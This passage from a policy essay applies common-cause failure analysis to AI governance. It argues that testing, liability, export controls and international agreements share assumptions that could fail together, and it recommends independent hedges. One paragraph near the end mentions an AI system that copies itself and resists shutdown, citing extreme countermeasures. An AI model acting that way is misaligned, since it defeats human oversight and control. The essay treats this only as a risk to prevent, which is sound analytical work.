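Suppose pre-release testing and a proposed safety law each have a 30% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 9%. But suppose that when testing misses a danger, the resulting incident alarms the public and cuts the law's chance of failure to 15%. The chance that both fail is then only 4.5%.

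Something like this happened in Australia, where the Medicare breach led the government to plan mandatory incident reporting. But an incident can raise political will only if people notice and survive it, and someone can explain what happened. If a model helps criminals undetected for a year, the public may not react. A very visible failure could also discredit regulators and make people less willing to trust them with more power.

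Losing its lead over China might similarly make America more open to an international agreement. President Trump cited that lead as a reason not to open up America's AI work to China, so a smaller lead might make cooperation more attractive to him or a successor. More efficient training would therefore make an agreement harder to verify but might make governments more eager for one.

### Fast and slow progress

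The speed of AI progress affects every strategy, but slower progress is not always better. The table is again the author's analysis.

| Strategy | If progress is slow | If progress is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Compute rules | Regulators can revise thresholds in time | Thresholds go out of date before a law can change |
| Export controls | China has time to build its own chip industry | A short lead may matter more, but it may be too short to use |
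| Pre-release testing | Testers can replace old tests | Models outgrow tests and may do harm before release |
| Laws for large developers | Smaller developers have time to catch up | New dangers appear at the largest developers, perhaps unseen |
| Step-by-step regulation | Regulators can learn from small incidents | Serious harm may come before the next review |
| Liability | Courts can settle who is responsible | Harm may come before any important ruling |
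| International agreements | States can build verification systems, but a long halt gets harder to enforce | States need an agreement most and have least time to negotiate one |

Step-by-step regulation, liability and international agreements all assume that AI progress will be slow enough for institutions to respond, so fast progress could make all three fail together. Adding emergency powers over the largest developers would help if progress were fast, provided that officials had the powers in advance and could see how companies were using their models internally.

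### What survives if the probabilities are guesses

Nobody knows whether a shared assumption has a 1% or a 20% chance of failing. The table varies only that chance and keeps each of the five strategies at a 30% chance of failing.

| Chance that the shared assumption fails | Chance that all five strategies fail | Compared with independent strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 5 times |
| 3% | 3.2% | 13 times |
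| 10% | 10% | 41 times |
| 20% | 20% | 82 times |

Engineers also sometimes have to guess β. Rausand and Lundteigen say that analysts may set it by expert judgement, a checklist or real data. Critics of one widely used checklist, from the international standard IEC 61508, say that its questions are ambiguous and its scores seem arbitrary. The checklist gives values of β between 1% and 10% for sensors, much lower than the one third in the original example. With β at 10%, the shared assumption would fail 3% of the time, and the five strategies would still fail together 13 times as often as if they were independent.

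The nuclear industry has gradually replaced some of these guesses with data. *Developing Generic Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Ma, Atwood and Schroeder, 2021) describes a database of common-cause failures at US plants that goes back to 1980. Analysts later left out the records before 1997 because such failures had become much rarer, so even good data can go out of date. AI governance has no comparable record.

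If the failure of one assumption would defeat every strategy, the chance that they all fail is at least as high as the chance that the assumption fails, however many such strategies a government adds. A government could use the strategy table to see which strategies share an assumption without estimating how likely it is to fail. For example, if a signpost showed that model weights were no longer secure, officials would know to review every strategy marked "yes" in the row for that assumption, including those run by other departments.

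### Hedges

Strategies that rely on few of the shared assumptions are the most valuable additions. Resilience against biological and cyber attacks is the best example. A hospital with offline backups can restore its records whether the attacker used a frontier model, a stolen one or a small open-weight one. Disease surveillance can detect an outbreak even if no one knows who trained the model that helped cause it. Neither depends on monitoring compute, testing models or getting honest reports from developers.

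In the first example, adding an independent strategy that failed half the time cut the chance of total failure from 10% to 5%. So resilience could be worth the effort even if it often failed.

Building defences still shares some assumptions with other strategies. Governments have to fund the work and employ people who can do it, although backups and stockpiles remain useful for a while after political interest fades. Fast AI progress could produce new attacks before defences are ready. Defenders who rely on AI to find software flaws may also miss the same flaws as the AI that wrote the software.

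Resilience against biological and cyber attacks would also do less against an AI system that could copy itself and resist being shut down. Barnett cites a RAND report that covers extreme responses to such a system, including electromagnetic pulses and shutting down the global internet, and he warns that even these might not work. Governments therefore still need strategies to prevent anyone from building or releasing such a system.

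Governments can also work directly to make the shared assumptions more likely to hold. In the first example, halving the shared assumption's chance of failing helped as much as adding the independent strategy. Better security for model weights would support at least five of the seven strategies, and higher pay for technical officials would support at least six. Narayanan and colleagues similarly argue for investing in conditions that many proposals need, such as channels for sharing information.

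A regulator could reduce what the strategies have in common, for example by using two testing laboratories that develop their methods independently and use different AI models. Two laboratories would cost more and might disagree, but a disagreement would show officials where to look more closely.

Dung and Mai suggest keeping alternative alignment methods in reserve in case conditions change. While compute thresholds still work, legislators could similarly draft a law that does not depend on them. The draft would take few resources to write, but officials would have to keep it up to date.
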